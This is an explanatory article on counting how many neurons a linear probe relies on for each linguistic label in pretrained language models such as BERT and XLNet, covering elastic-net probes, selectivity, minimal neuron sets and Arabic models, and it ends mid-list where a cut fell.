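# How many neurons a probe needs for each linguistic label in a pretrained language model

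## What do "neuron", "probe" and "label" mean here?

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words from a large body of text. As it processes a sentence, it turns each word into long lists of numbers, called activations. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning in advance, and probing is one way to find out what information they hold. Annotators first give each word in a text a label, such as noun, verb or place name. A researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the activations, and checks how often it is right.

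A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not how many neurons carry it. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) reports how many neurons a probe relied on for each label in four models. The probe relied on fewer neurons for interjections such as "oh" and for the word "to" than for plural proper nouns such as "Carolinas".

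### From a sentence to a score

The base version of BERT learned by filling in masked words and predicting whether one sentence follows another. When it reads "Well, IKEA moved to the Carolinas", it first looks up a vector, an ordered list of 768 numbers, for each word. The vector for "well" from this first step, called the embedding layer, is much the same in any sentence. Twelve more layers then rework the vector one after another, mixing in information from the other words, and each produces a new vector of 768 numbers. "Well" ends up with 13 vectors, which joined end to end make 13 × 768 = 9,984 numbers. A rare word may enter the model in several pieces, and Durrani and colleagues then use the last piece to represent the whole word.

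Each of those 9,984 positions is a neuron. This meaning is looser than the textbook one, where a neuron is a single unit that adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function. Durrani and colleagues say in a footnote that they mean one dimension of a representation, even if a whole transformer block (one of BERT's twelve layers) produced it. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, apply the word more broadly, to one output dimension of any component. By that definition, an attention head, the part of a layer that gathers information from other words, has 64 neurons. They note that other researchers call these "features", "experts" or "units". The main studies mostly count dimensions of layer outputs, and a different choice of unit might give different counts.

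The probe in the 2020 study is linear. It has one weight per neuron for each label, multiplies every activation by its weight, and adds up the products:

score of label t = θ₁,ₜ z₁ + θ₂,ₜ z₂ + … + θ₉₉₈₄,ₜ z₉₉₈₄

Here z₁ is the activation of the first neuron, and θ₁,ₜ is the weight that connects it to label t. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the probe predicts the label with the highest probability. With 44 labels, the probe has 439,296 weights. Training changes only these weights, not the language model's.

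A neuron whose weight for a label is zero doesn't affect that label's score. Linear probes suit this kind of work because researchers can rank the neurons by the size of their weights and count how many of the top ones the probe uses for a label. A label is localised if the probe relies on few neurons for it and distributed if the probe relies on many, though no agreed number separates the two. The terms refer only to the number of neurons, so thirty neurons scattered over all 13 layers of BERT would still make a label localised. However, Durrani and colleagues sometimes use "localised" for labels whose neurons cluster in one layer.

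### The label sets

A label exists only inside a tagging scheme, and different schemes cut up the same sentence differently. Under three of them the example comes out like this (the punctuation marks, left out here, get labels too):

| Word | Penn Treebank | Universal Dependencies | Semantic tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | UH (interjection) | INTJ | ITJ (interjection) |
| IKEA | NNP (proper noun, singular) | PROPN | ORG (organisation) |
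| moved | VBD (verb, past tense) | VERB | EPS (event, simple past) |
| to | TO | ADP (adposition) | REL (relation) |
| the | DT (determiner) | DET | DEF (definite) |
| Carolinas | NNPS (proper noun, plural) | PROPN | GPE (geo-political entity) |

The Penn Treebank, made between 1989 and 1996, is a collection of English text with grammatical annotation. Taylor, Marcus and Santorini, in *The Penn Treebank*, list 36 part-of-speech tags and 12 more for punctuation and currency signs, while Durrani and colleagues report 44 labels for their version of the task. Singular common nouns such as "llama" are tagged NN, and plural ones NNS. An earlier scheme had many tags that applied to only one word. The designers of the Penn Treebank tried to eliminate such tags, but TO is still one. Santorini (1990), in *Part-of-Speech Tagging Guidelines for the Penn Treebank Project*, tells annotators to use it for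 every "to", whether a preposition or an infinitive marker.

*Universal POS tags*, the tag list of the multilingual annotation project Universal Dependencies, has only 17 tags. It doesn't separate singular from plural in either nouns or names. The Penn tag TO has no counterpart, because "to" is tagged as an adposition in "moved to the Carolinas" and as a particle in "wants to move". A probe for TO only has to recognize one word, but a probe for the Universal Dependencies tags has to distinguish its two uses, so a neuron count for TO can't simply be carried over from one scheme to the other.

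Semantic tags sort words by what they contribute to the meaning of a sentence. Bjerva, Plank and Bos (2016), in *Semantic Tagging with Deep Residual Networks*, proposed them because part-of-speech tags miss distinctions that matter for meaning. The Penn scheme tags "every", "no" and "some" all as DT, though "every" expresses generality, "no" expresses negation and "some" expresses existence. Abzianidze and Bos (2017), in *Towards Universal Semantic Tagging*, revised the set to 73 tags in 13 groups, and the 2020 study also has 73 semantic labels. These labels include organisations (ORG), locations (LOC) and equating (EQA), as in "as tall as you". The abbreviations LOC and EQA come from the 2016 version.

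Durrani and colleagues added two syntax tasks. Chunking splits a sentence into short phrases, and its 22 labels mark a word's place in its phrase. For example, B-VP marks the first word of a verb phrase, and I-PRT marks a word inside a particle chunk. Supertagging labels describe how a word combines with its neighbours. There are 1,272 of them, too many to chart one by one.

### Types, tokens and word classes

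A word type is a distinct word form, and a token is one occurrence of it in text. "The dog saw the cat" has five tokens but four types, because "the" occurs twice.

Linguists also sort parts of speech by how readily they gain new types. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call a class closed if its membership is relatively fixed, as with prepositions, and open if speakers keep adding to it, as they did with "iPhone" and "to fax". Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* lists 65 pronoun types and 15,351 pronoun tokens for GUM, an English corpus, or about 236 tokens per type. For nouns in the same release, it lists 6,628 types and 31,571 tokens, or fewer than five tokens per type. A probe is given the same few pronouns many times, but many nouns only once or twice.

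Sources disagree on whether interjections are an open or a closed class. Universal Dependencies' *INTJ* defines an interjection as a word used mostly as an exclamation or part of one, with no syntactic tie to the words around it, and the project lists interjections as open-class. Jurafsky and Martin also call them a "smaller open class". But Durrani and colleagues, in their conclusion, use interjections as their example of closed-class words, which they say need fewer neurons than "polysemous words" such as nouns and adjectives. These sources mean the same category, since Universal Dependencies states that its English INTJ corresponds to the Penn label UH.

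Interjections fit the definition of an open class better than that of a closed one. The same page lists "lol" among the ten most frequent interjections and has a separate entry for "aaaaaggghhhhhh". The argument for calling the class closed is that it is small in ordinary text. In a different release of GUM, Universal Dependencies counts 170 interjection types and 2,480 tokens, which is closer to the figures for pronouns than to those for nouns. Manninen (2022) notes that linguists have rarely discussed the word-class status of interjections, even compared with that of adverbs. Calling the class closed cannot by itself explain a low count for UH.

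### Control tasks and selectivity

The number of types also matters because a probe can do well on a tagging task just by recognising words. According to Jurafsky and Martin, 86% of the word types in the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank have only one tag, and a tagger that gives each word its most frequent tag is right about 92% of the time. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to match the vector for "walk" with "verb" without learning anything about the word's role in a sentence.

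Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much of this a probe can do. They keep the text and the set of labels but give every word type a label at random. Suppose the draw for three words is:

- "to" gets NNPS
- "well" gets DT
- "Carolinas" gets UH

Every token then takes the label of its type, so "well" is DT both in "Well, IKEA moved" and in "she sings well". (The draw follows the real frequencies of the labels, so common labels stay common.) Nothing about English connects "well" with determiners. The only way to get it right is to identify the word from its vector and remember what the draw assigned to it, separately for each type. This is the control task, and selectivity is the difference between two accuracies:

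selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, an older model built from recurrent networks. A linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer was about as accurate on the real task, at 97.3%, but it reached 92.8% on the control task's random labels, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe could therefore have memorised nearly everything it got right, which its accuracy on the real task alone would not show.

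These results are part of the reason Durrani and colleagues chose a linear probe, and they report its selectivity. With all 9,984 neurons of BERT, the part-of-speech probe has an accuracy of 96.04% and a selectivity of 14.45, so it gets almost 82% of the random labels right. When it is retrained on the 400 neurons that rank highest for the task, its accuracy is 95.86% and its selectivity rises to 31.68. Durrani and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of less memorisation. That seems fair, but some of the rise was to be expected, because a probe with 400 inputs has far fewer weights in which to store arbitrary pairs, and they picked those neurons for the real task, not the random one. Hewitt and Liang had also seen selectivity rise, from 26.0 to 33.0, when they restricted their linear probe in another way.

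Selectivity remains a standard check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents a high value as evidence that the representation really encodes the property. But a high value is hard to interpret this directly, because the control score depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. The random labels are easier to learn when it is easier to tell from a vector which word it belongs to. When Hewitt and Liang compared two layers of ELMo, the first gave slightly better tagging accuracy, but selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. They suspected this was because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

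*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through a prompt to the model. The probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which gave it the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the representation can't help a probe learn random labels.

The selectivity check is even weaker for a single label. Durrani and colleagues report selectivity for whole tasks, so a good figure for part-of-speech tagging does not show that the count for UH or NNPS is reliable. For TO, identifying the label is the same as identifying the word, because the label covers exactly one word. A low count for TO might mean that BERT has a few neurons specifically for "to". But it might also arise because such a common word is easy to pick out from almost any set of vectors, or because of how the probe was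 trained, which affects how many neurons share the weight.

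## How are the neurons for each label counted?

Durrani and colleagues counted neurons with a method called linguistic correlation analysis. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues had developed it on recurrent networks for translation and language modelling (*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, 2018). The method trains one linear probe for all the labels of a task and sorts each label's weights by size. The count for a label is the number of its largest weights needed to reach a set share of its total weight.

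### The elastic-net probe

Training looks for the weights that make this sum, the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σ log P(correct label of the word) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The first sum runs over the words of the training text and is small when the probe gives high probabilities to the correct labels. The other two sums run over all the probe's weights and penalise large ones, with λ₁ and λ₂ setting the strength of each penalty. Statisticians call this combination of penalties an elastic net.

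The L1 penalty, λ₁ Σ|θ|, grows with the absolute size of each weight. It pulls a tiny weight towards zero as hard as a large one, so a weight that hardly improves the predictions goes to zero. The L2 penalty, λ₂ Σθ², grows with the square of each weight. Its pull weakens as a weight shrinks, so it makes weights small without making them zero.

The two penalties also treat duplicates differently. Suppose two neurons carry exactly the same signal, and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on it. If one neuron gets all the weight, the L1 sum is 2 and the L2 sum is 4. If each gets 1, both sums are 2. Splitting the weight therefore lowers the L2 penalty but leaves the L1 penalty unchanged. *Evaluation of Forensic Data Using Logistic Regression-Based Classification Methods* explains that L2 draws the weights of correlated variables towards each other, whereas L1 used alone keeps one of them and drops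 the rest. According to *When are novel methods for analyzing complex chemical mixtures in epidemiology beneficial?*, the variable L1 keeps tends to be arbitrary, and the selections can be unstable even with an elastic net.

Dalvi and colleagues used both L1 and L2 penalties because they expected some properties to be encoded in single neurons and others in groups. The count for a label therefore depends partly on the penalties. If ten neurons duplicate each other, a stronger L2 penalty gives each some weight, so several may be counted, whereas L1 alone might put all the weight on one.

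NeuroX, the toolkit that contains the researchers' code, trains the probe with a standard gradient method and has no step that sets small weights to zero, so useless weights usually end up tiny but not exactly zero. Counting the non-zero weights would then include almost every neuron, which is a good reason to count by share of the total weight instead.

### From weights to a count

The count for one label takes four steps:

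1. Take the absolute value of each of the label's weights. A large negative weight is strong evidence against the label, so it matters as much as a large positive one.
2. Sort the neurons from the largest value to the smallest.
3. Add up the values from the top until the total reaches a set share of the label's weight mass, which is the sum of all its absolute weights.
4. Count the neurons used, including the one that reached the cut-off.

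Dalvi and colleagues set the share at 25%.

An invented example shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose a model has only ten neurons, and a probe for many labels has these weights for two of them:

- Label A: 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0
- Label B: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1

Both labels have a weight mass of 10, so at 25% the total has to reach 2.5. Label A reaches that with its first neuron, while label B needs three. The table also gives the counts for two other cut-offs and for a label C with five weights of 2 and five of 0.

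| Share of weight mass | Label A | Label B | Label C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 9 | 5 |

At a 25% cut-off, label B has three times as many neurons as label A, but at 90% it has only one and a half times as many. The cut-off can also change which label has more neurons. Label A has fewer than label C at 25% but more at 90%, because label A has one very large weight and many small ones. A 25% cut-off leaves out the small weights, so it mostly measures whether a few weights are much larger than the rest.

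### One ranking for the whole task

To find out how many neurons the whole task needs, the researchers merge the labels' lists into a single ranking. They start with a very small share of the weight mass, such as 1%, and put each label's top neurons at that share at the front of the ranking. Then they raise the share a little and append any of each label's top neurons that are not yet in the ranking. They repeat this step until the share reaches 100%.

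In this ranking of the ten-neuron example, the neurons are numbered from left to right, label C is left out, the share rises in steps of 10%, and ties go to the higher-numbered neuron. The first step adds neuron 1 for label A and neuron 10 for label B. Neuron 1 holds 40% of label A's mass, so the next three steps add only neurons 9, 8 and 7, all for label B. The complete ranking is 1 and 10, then 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2. Neurons 10, 9 and 8 rank near the top for the task although their weights for label A are zero.

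Positions in the ranking are approximate. NeuroX puts neurons that enter at the same step in arbitrary order, so neurons 1 and 10 are effectively tied. Every label also contributes equally, regardless of how many words have it, so the top neuron for a label with fifty examples enters at the same step as the top neuron for a label with fifty thousand.

### Choosing the penalties

In 2018, Dalvi and colleagues chose the weights of the L1 and L2 penalties, λ₁ and λ₂, by hand. They tried values from 0 to 1 on English part-of-speech tagging, where the probe had an accuracy of 94.01% without penalties. An L1 penalty of 0.001 alone reduced accuracy to 82.80%, while an L2 penalty of 0.001 alone reduced it only to 93.71%. They settled on 0.00001 for both, which gave 93.40%, and used these values in all their experiments.

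Durrani and colleagues found manual selection "cumbersome and error-prone" and in 2020 replaced it with a score:

S(λ₁, λ₂) = 0.5 × (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 × (A_free − A_pen)

A_top is the probe's accuracy using only the top 20% of the ranked neurons, and A_bottom is its accuracy using only the bottom 20%. In both cases, the researchers mask all other neurons, which means setting their activations to zero without changing the trained weights. A_free is the accuracy of a probe trained without penalties, and A_pen is the accuracy of one trained with the penalties being tested. The researchers try many pairs of penalties and keep the pair with the highest score.

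The first half of the score rewards a ranking that separates useful neurons from useless ones, and the second half subtracts for lost accuracy. The first half can easily be much larger. For BERT's part-of-speech probe, test accuracy is 90.16% with the top neurons and 16.86% with the bottom ones, which adds 36.65 points to the score, whereas losing five points of overall accuracy would subtract only 2.5. The search therefore favours penalties that concentrate the probe's performance in its top neurons, and this may explain some of the concentration seen in the counts.

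The penalties also differed between tasks. For BERT, the L1 penalty λ₁ was 0.001 for part-of-speech and semantic tagging, 0.0001 for chunking and 0.00001 for supertagging. In this respect, it is fair to compare two part-of-speech labels, because they share a probe, but not a part-of-speech label with a chunking label.

The published versions of the search differ slightly. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, describe the same masking in the text, but their pseudocode trains new probes on the top and bottom neurons before comparing them. Retraining would greatly narrow the gap between top and bottom and give lost accuracy more influence on the choice. A smaller mismatch is that NeuroX computes the L2 penalty as the square root of the sum of squares. According to the notes in the code, a different λ₂ can make up for this, but the same λ₂ has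 a different strength in the code than in the formula.

### The minimal neuron set

With the penalties fixed and the neurons ranked, Durrani and colleagues look for the smallest set that can do the whole task:

1. Train a probe on all the neurons and record its accuracy.
2. Train a new probe on only the top 1% of the ranking.
3. If its accuracy is more than 0.5 points below that of the full probe, add the next 1% and train again.
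4. Stop when the accuracy is close enough.

One per cent of BERT's neurons is about 100. This loop produced the 400 part-of-speech neurons from the selectivity check, as well as 400 neurons for semantic tagging, 1,000 for chunking and 1,500 for supertagging. When Durrani and colleagues allowed a loss of 2 points instead of 0.5, the part-of-speech set shrank to 250 neurons.

These sizes are rough. In 2023, Durrani and colleagues reported 5% of BERT's neurons for part-of-speech tagging, compared with 4% in 2020, even though they used a limit of 1 point, which should give a smaller set than a limit of 0.5. The loop also only tries sets that start at the top of one ranking, so a smaller set with a different mix of neurons might do as well as the "minimal" one.

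### Two numbers that are easy to confuse

The number of neurons for a single label comes from the weights of the full probe. It measures how the weight for that label is spread across neurons, not how many neurons the label needs, although the papers write that a label "required" few or many. Nobody trained a probe on only the top neurons for NNPS, for example, to see whether it could still recognise plural proper nouns. The researchers did test the minimal neuron set by training a new probe on the chosen neurons, but they checked its accuracy on the whole task, so the 400 neurons for part-of-speech tagging serve all 44 labels together.

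Accuracy on the whole task doesn't show how well a probe predicts each label. If a label covers one word in a thousand, a probe can miss every instance of it and lose only 0.1 points of accuracy, well within the limit of 0.5. Checking each label would have taken little work, since NeuroX can report a separate score for each one.

It is also unclear what share of the weight mass Durrani and colleagues used for their 2020 counts. Dalvi and colleagues say they used 25% for theirs. Durrani and colleagues say that they counted the neurons that the ranking algorithm selects for each label, and in 2023 they describe a similar chart as showing the neurons "in the minimal set". They most likely raised the share until the merged lists contained as many neurons as the minimal set, and then counted the neurons in each label's list.

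If so, the share depends on the size of the minimal set. In the ten-neuron example, a set of three neurons corresponds to a share of 20%, with one neuron for label A and two for label B. A set of five corresponds to 40%, with one for label A and four for label B. The counts would also depend on how much the labels overlap. If no two of the 44 part-of-speech labels shared a neuron, a set of 400 would give each label about nine neurons on average, and the average can be higher only if labels share neurons. One model could therefore have higher counts than another with a minimal set of the same size, because its labels share more neurons.

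A trained probe can rely on neurons that a new probe could largely do without. Dalvi and colleagues trained a probe to predict English part-of-speech tags from the neurons of their translation model, and it was 93.5% accurate. When they masked all but the top 10% of neurons, its accuracy fell to 69.8%, and with only the bottom 10% it fell to 15.8%, so the probe clearly relied on its top neurons. But new probes trained on the same two sets reached 89.1% and 80.6%. The bottom neurons also held much of the information, although the first probe had made little use of it.

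The difference is even smaller in BERT. In the 2023 study, a part-of-speech probe was right 95.92% of the time when trained on the top 5% of neurons, 94.12% with the same number chosen at random, and 93.20% with the bottom 5%. Accuracy on this task therefore hardly depends on using the top neurons.

In the ten-neuron example, suppose all ten neurons carry the same signal for label B, and the L2 penalty has spread the weight evenly over them. Any one of them with a weight of 10 would produce the same score, so label B needs only one neuron, although its count at 25% is three. Now suppose that each of the seven neurons with non-zero weights for label A contributes something the others lack. (A neuron's signals for the two labels can differ if its activations vary differently across candidate words for A than across candidates for B.) Label A then needs all seven, although its count is one.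 The method would call label A more localised than label B, but a test of accuracy would rank them in the opposite order.

### When weights are comparable

Sorting neurons by weight makes sense only if their activations vary on similar scales, because the probe multiplies each activation by its weight. If one neuron varies between −10 and 10, a weight of 0.1 lets it move the score by up to 1 in either direction. A neuron that varies between −0.1 and 0.1 needs a weight of 10 to do the same. The two have equal influence, but the second would rank far above the first. The penalties have the opposite effect, because they discourage large weights and so lead the probe to favour neurons with large activations.

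The usual remedy is to standardise each neuron first, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Adaptive group-regularized logistic elastic net regression* assumes standardised inputs. Neither the NeuroX probe code nor the 2023 pseudocode includes this step, so a NeuroX user would have to rescale the activations beforehand. Standardising matters more when the probe's input is 13 layers joined end to end, since whole layers might differ in scale.

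Suppose that neuron 1 in the example varies only a quarter as much as the other nine. After standardising, a weight of 1 would give it the same influence as the 4 did before. Label A would then have seven equal weights and a mass of 7, and its count at 25% would rise from one neuron to two. Label B's would stay at three. The model would be the same, but the gap between the two labels would be half as large. (A newly trained probe might shift the weights further, because the penalties would act on them differently.)

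A label's weights also depend on the other labels in the task. The softmax function depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to a neuron's weight for every label leaves all the predictions unchanged. *A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach* uses this fact to rewrite all the weights relative to one reference label. Many sets of weights therefore make identical predictions, and training selects the set with the smallest penalty. With only two labels, the smallest penalty under an elastic net comes from equal and opposite weights, so the two labels always have the same count. Labels A and B therefore had to belong to a larger set. With more labels, a weight reflects how well a neuron separates one label from the rest, so if an annotator merged two of the other labels, the count could change without any change in the language model.

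### A separate probe for each label

A stricter method trains and tests a separate probe for each label. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used it on more than 100 properties, including parts of speech, in seven language models. Each probe is a yes-or-no classifier, for example for whether a word is a verb, and may use at most k neurons from one layer. These neurons are units inside the feed-forward part of the layer, not dimensions of its output. One version of the method starts with k = 256, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, retrains the probe, and repeats with smaller k until one neuron is left.

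They score each probe by its F1 on text that it has not seen. F1 combines precision, the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A probe that always answers "no" to a rare label has high accuracy, but its F1 is zero because it finds none of the true cases. Measuring F1 at each number of neurons, k, gives a curve. To turn the curve into a count, a researcher could set a target, such as 95% of the F1 that a probe reaches with all the neurons, and report the smallest k that meets it. It would then be reasonable to say that this kind of probe needs k neurons for the label, at least among the sets that the search tried. Finding the best possible set is very hard in general, but for small k Gurnee and colleagues also use an algorithm that can prove its choice is optimal.

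The target is still a choice, as the share of weight mass was, but its meaning is easier to state. This method measures how few neurons are enough, while the elastic net's count reflects how many carry the signal. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe limited to the fewest neurons may leave out important ones that are redundant. For a label like B, with ten copies of one signal, this method would count one neuron, while the elastic net would spread the weight over all ten. Both counts are useful, but only the first is the number of neurons a probe needs.

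A low count also means more if the same number of random neurons does worse. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, when they searched for neurons that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They trained an L1 probe on all the layers of a model together and adjusted the penalty until the number of non-zero weights was within 5% of a target. Then they trained a new probe, with an L2 penalty, on only the selected neurons, and did the same with 30 random sets of equal size. With 0.01% of the neurons, or about ten, the probe still worked well on BLiMP, a standard test of grammatical knowledge. The random sets also contained some of the signal, but the gap between them and the selected neurons grew as the sets got smaller. Grammaticality is a property of whole sentences, not a tag like NNPS or UH,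 but the same procedure would work for tags, with one series of probes for each.

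## Which labels get few neurons and which get many?

Labels that cover a handful of words, such as determiners, months of the year or the word "to", usually get few neurons, while nouns, verbs and names get many. Researchers have found this pattern in recurrent translation models, in English, French and German transformers, and in nine models of Arabic. However, Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad took part in all of these studies and used the same basic method each time, so the results are not independent.

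### The first counts, in translation models

Dalvi and colleagues trained their own recurrent networks to translate between English and French and from German into English. The part of each network that reads the source sentence has about 2,000 neurons. They ran 20,000 sentences through it, labeled the words with automatic taggers, trained the probe, and counted each label's neurons at 25% of its weight mass.

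Nouns, verbs and adjectives each needed several dozen neurons to reach the cut-off. Fewer than ten were enough for wh-adverbs ("when", "where", "why", "how"), sentence-ending punctuation, and German postpositions, which come after their noun, such as "zufolge" ("according to"). Among the semantic labels, months of the year took only a couple of neurons, while locations were spread over many. In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues also list articles among the labels that need few neurons and events among those that need many.

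Looking at single neurons makes the low counts easier to believe. In the English–French model, the ten words that most strongly activate one neuron are the names of nine months and "presidential". A probe that gives this neuron a large weight can recognise a month with little information from other neurons.

The part-of-speech counts are harder to interpret because the probe tagged 93.5% of English words correctly, only slightly more than the 91.6% achieved by choosing each word's most frequent tag. Its weights may therefore mainly show which neurons identify particular words. The gap was wider for semantic tags, at 90.1% against 84.2%.

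The counts also depend on how finely the labels divide the words. For the French future tense, Dalvi and colleagues found several neurons when the labels separated third person singular from plural, but only one when a single label covered the whole tense.

### The same pattern in pretrained models

In 2020, Durrani and colleagues applied the method to four pretrained models. ELMo has three layers of 1,024 neurons (3,072 in total). Transformer-ELMo (T-ELMo) replaces ELMo's recurrent network with a transformer and has seven layers of the same width (7,168 neurons). BERT and XLNet have the same number and size of layers, with 9,984 neurons each, but XLNet learned by predicting words one at a time in varying orders instead of filling in masked words as BERT did.

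They published the counts for each label as bar charts, and their text says which labels are lower or higher without giving figures. These are the contrasts they single out:

| Task | Fewer neurons | More neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | interjections (UH), the word "to" (TO) | plural proper nouns (NNPS) |
| Semantic tagging | equating (EQA), as in "as tall as you" | organisations (ORG) |
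| Chunking | words inside a particle chunk (I-PRT) | first words of verb phrases (B-VP) |

They report that UH and TO had fewer neurons than NNPS across the models, and that I-PRT was low across them too.

In the 2023 journal version, Durrani and colleagues dropped the two ELMo models and added RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT. Determiners and numbers needed as few as 10 neurons. The chart scales give a rough idea of the most neurons a label needed, running to about 80 for part-of-speech labels, 150 for semantic labels and 300 for chunking labels.

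Durrani and colleagues describe determiners and numbers as closed classes, which is odd for numbers, since a text can always contain a new one. The five words they list as most strongly activating one of RoBERTa's number neurons are "23", "28", "7.567", "56" and "43". Evidently, a label can need few neurons even if it doesn't have a small, fixed set of words.

### How many neurons a whole task takes

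The counts for single labels come from probes that tag every word, so the table gives the number of neurons needed for the whole task. It lists the sizes of the minimal neuron sets from 2020, which were found by allowing accuracy to drop by up to 0.5 points. The brackets show the probe's accuracy with all neurons, then its accuracy after retraining on only the selected ones.

| Task | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
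|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 400 (96.04 → 95.86) | 400 (96.13 → 96.49) | 430 (96.39 → 96.07) | 368 (96.48 → 96.22) |
| Semantic tagging | 400 (92.09 → 92.12) | 400 (92.64 → 92.62) | 716 (91.94 → 91.97) | 307 (93.29 → 93.17) |
| Chunking | 1,000 (95.01 → 94.99) | 1,000 (94.62 → 94.17) | 860 (93.43 → 93.37) | 983 (93.14 → 93.08) |
| Supertagging | 1,500 (92.16 → 92.36) | 1,500 (92.55 → 92.39) | 2,365 (91.70 → 91.39) | 1,014 (91.19 → 90.95) |

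(Two entries are uncertain. The appendix gives ELMo's part-of-speech set as 320 neurons, although 368 matches the stated share of 12%. The 2023 version has XLNet's two chunking accuracies the other way round.)

A probe for part of speech needs almost as many neurons in ELMo as in BERT, although ELMo has less than a third as many neurons in total. That is 12% of ELMo's neurons, compared with 4% of BERT's. Which model looks more "localised" therefore depends on whether one compares neuron counts or percentages.

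Durrani and colleagues conclude that syntactic tasks need more neurons than tasks about single words. The number of labels can't explain this for chunking, which has half as many labels as part-of-speech tagging but needs two and a half times as many neurons in BERT. Chunking may need more neurons partly because its probe had less training data, with 8,881 sentences compared to 36,557 for part-of-speech tagging. But a shortage of data can't explain why supertagging also needs many neurons, since its probe had 39,101 training sentences.

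The number of neurons needed depends on the permitted loss. When Durrani and colleagues raised it to 2 points, T-ELMo's supertagging set shrank from 2,365 neurons to 716, and BERT's from 1,500 to 698. But the two syntactic tasks, chunking and supertagging, still took more neurons than part-of-speech or semantic tagging in all four models. The 2023 study found the same shares for BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, at 5% of neurons for part-of-speech and semantic tagging and 10% for chunking. Supertagging took about 15%.

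### Where in the model the neurons lie

Because the probe reads all the layers at once, its results also show which layer supplies most of a label's neurons. In the 2020 results, the neurons for foreign words (FW) came mainly from the last layers (13 in BERT, 11 in XLNet, 7 in T-ELMo and 3 in ELMo), while those for adjectives (JJ) and locations (LOC) came mainly from layer 0 or 1. BERT's 13 layers would end at 12 if the first one is layer 0, so the numbering can't be quite right, but the contrast between early and late layers is clear.

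Durrani and colleagues report the same contrast for RoBERTa and suggest that models may identify common classes such as adjectives at the level of the word itself. The main layer differed from model to model for personal pronouns, plural nouns and one class of events.

Whole tasks follow a similar order. Neurons for predicting a word's suffix lie mostly in the first two layers, and neurons for supertagging lie mostly in the last layers. BERT follows this order least closely, with selected neurons in every layer, whereas XLNet's come from fewer layers and rarely from the embedding layer.

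### XLNet and shared neurons

A probe needs far fewer neurons for a single label in XLNet than in the other models, especially T-ELMo. Yet XLNet's minimal set of neurons for part-of-speech tagging is the same size as BERT's. Durrani and colleagues conclude that XLNet's neurons tend to belong to one label each, while the other models share neurons between labels.

The reasoning is simple arithmetic. Suppose each label has a list of neurons, and the lists together make up the selected set. Adding up the lengths of the lists counts a neuron once for every label that uses it, so

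average number of labels per neuron = (sum of all the labels' counts) ÷ (size of the selected set)

If the 44 part-of-speech labels had an average of 30 neurons each, their counts would add up to 1,320, so each neuron in a set of 400 would serve an average of 3.3 labels. If the average were 12 neurons per label, the counts would add up to 528, and each neuron would serve an average of 1.3 labels. (Both the 30 and the 12 are invented.) The average number of labels per neuron can't fall below 1, because every neuron in the set is on at least one label's list. If no labels shared neurons, the average would be about 9 neurons per label, the lowest possible for a set of 400.

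This minimum differs widely between tasks:

| Task | Labels | BERT's minimal set | Average count without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 44 | 400 | 9.1 |
| Semantic tagging | 73 | 400 | 5.5 |
| Chunking | 22 | 1,000 | 45.5 |
| Supertagging | 1,272 | 1,500 | 1.2 |

Whether a label has few or many neurons depends on its task. Forty neurons would be below average for a chunking label. The 2023 part-of-speech set had 499 neurons, which works out to an average of about 11 per label if no two labels shared any, and more if they did. A part-of-speech label with 40 neurons would be well above that minimum average, and the 10 neurons for determiners are only slightly below it.

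The argument about XLNet holds only if the lists together make up the minimal set, which is likely but not certain. If each list instead stopped at 25% of the label's weight mass, XLNet's low counts would mean only that a few neurons have very large weights for each label, and the labels might still share those neurons.

Different penalties probably don't explain the gap. The search gave BERT and XLNet the same L1 and L2 penalties in both part-of-speech and semantic tagging. It gave T-ELMo an L2 penalty only a tenth as strong, which should have concentrated the weight in fewer neurons, but T-ELMo's counts were higher. Differences in activation scale could still matter.

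Even if the average of 1.3 labels per neuron is right, most neurons could be used for one label and a few for ten. To find out which labels share neurons, researchers have to compare each label's list of neurons directly, as they later did for Arabic.

### Arabic

Abdelali, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Arabic Transformer Models*, counted neurons in nine models: five Arabic versions of BERT, Arabic versions of two related designs (ALBERT and ELECTRA), and two multilingual models. They made one important change to the method, which was to standardise the activations before training the probe. When a word entered the model in pieces, they also represented it by the average of the pieces instead of the last piece.

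The same pattern appeared in all nine models on a corpus of Modern Standard Arabic news with 42 labels. Interjections, personal pronouns and wh-adverbs had few neurons, while adjectives, proper nouns and past-tense verbs had many. Because the activations were on a common scale, this is the best evidence so far that the pattern doesn't come only from some neurons having larger activations than others.

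Three results fit less well:

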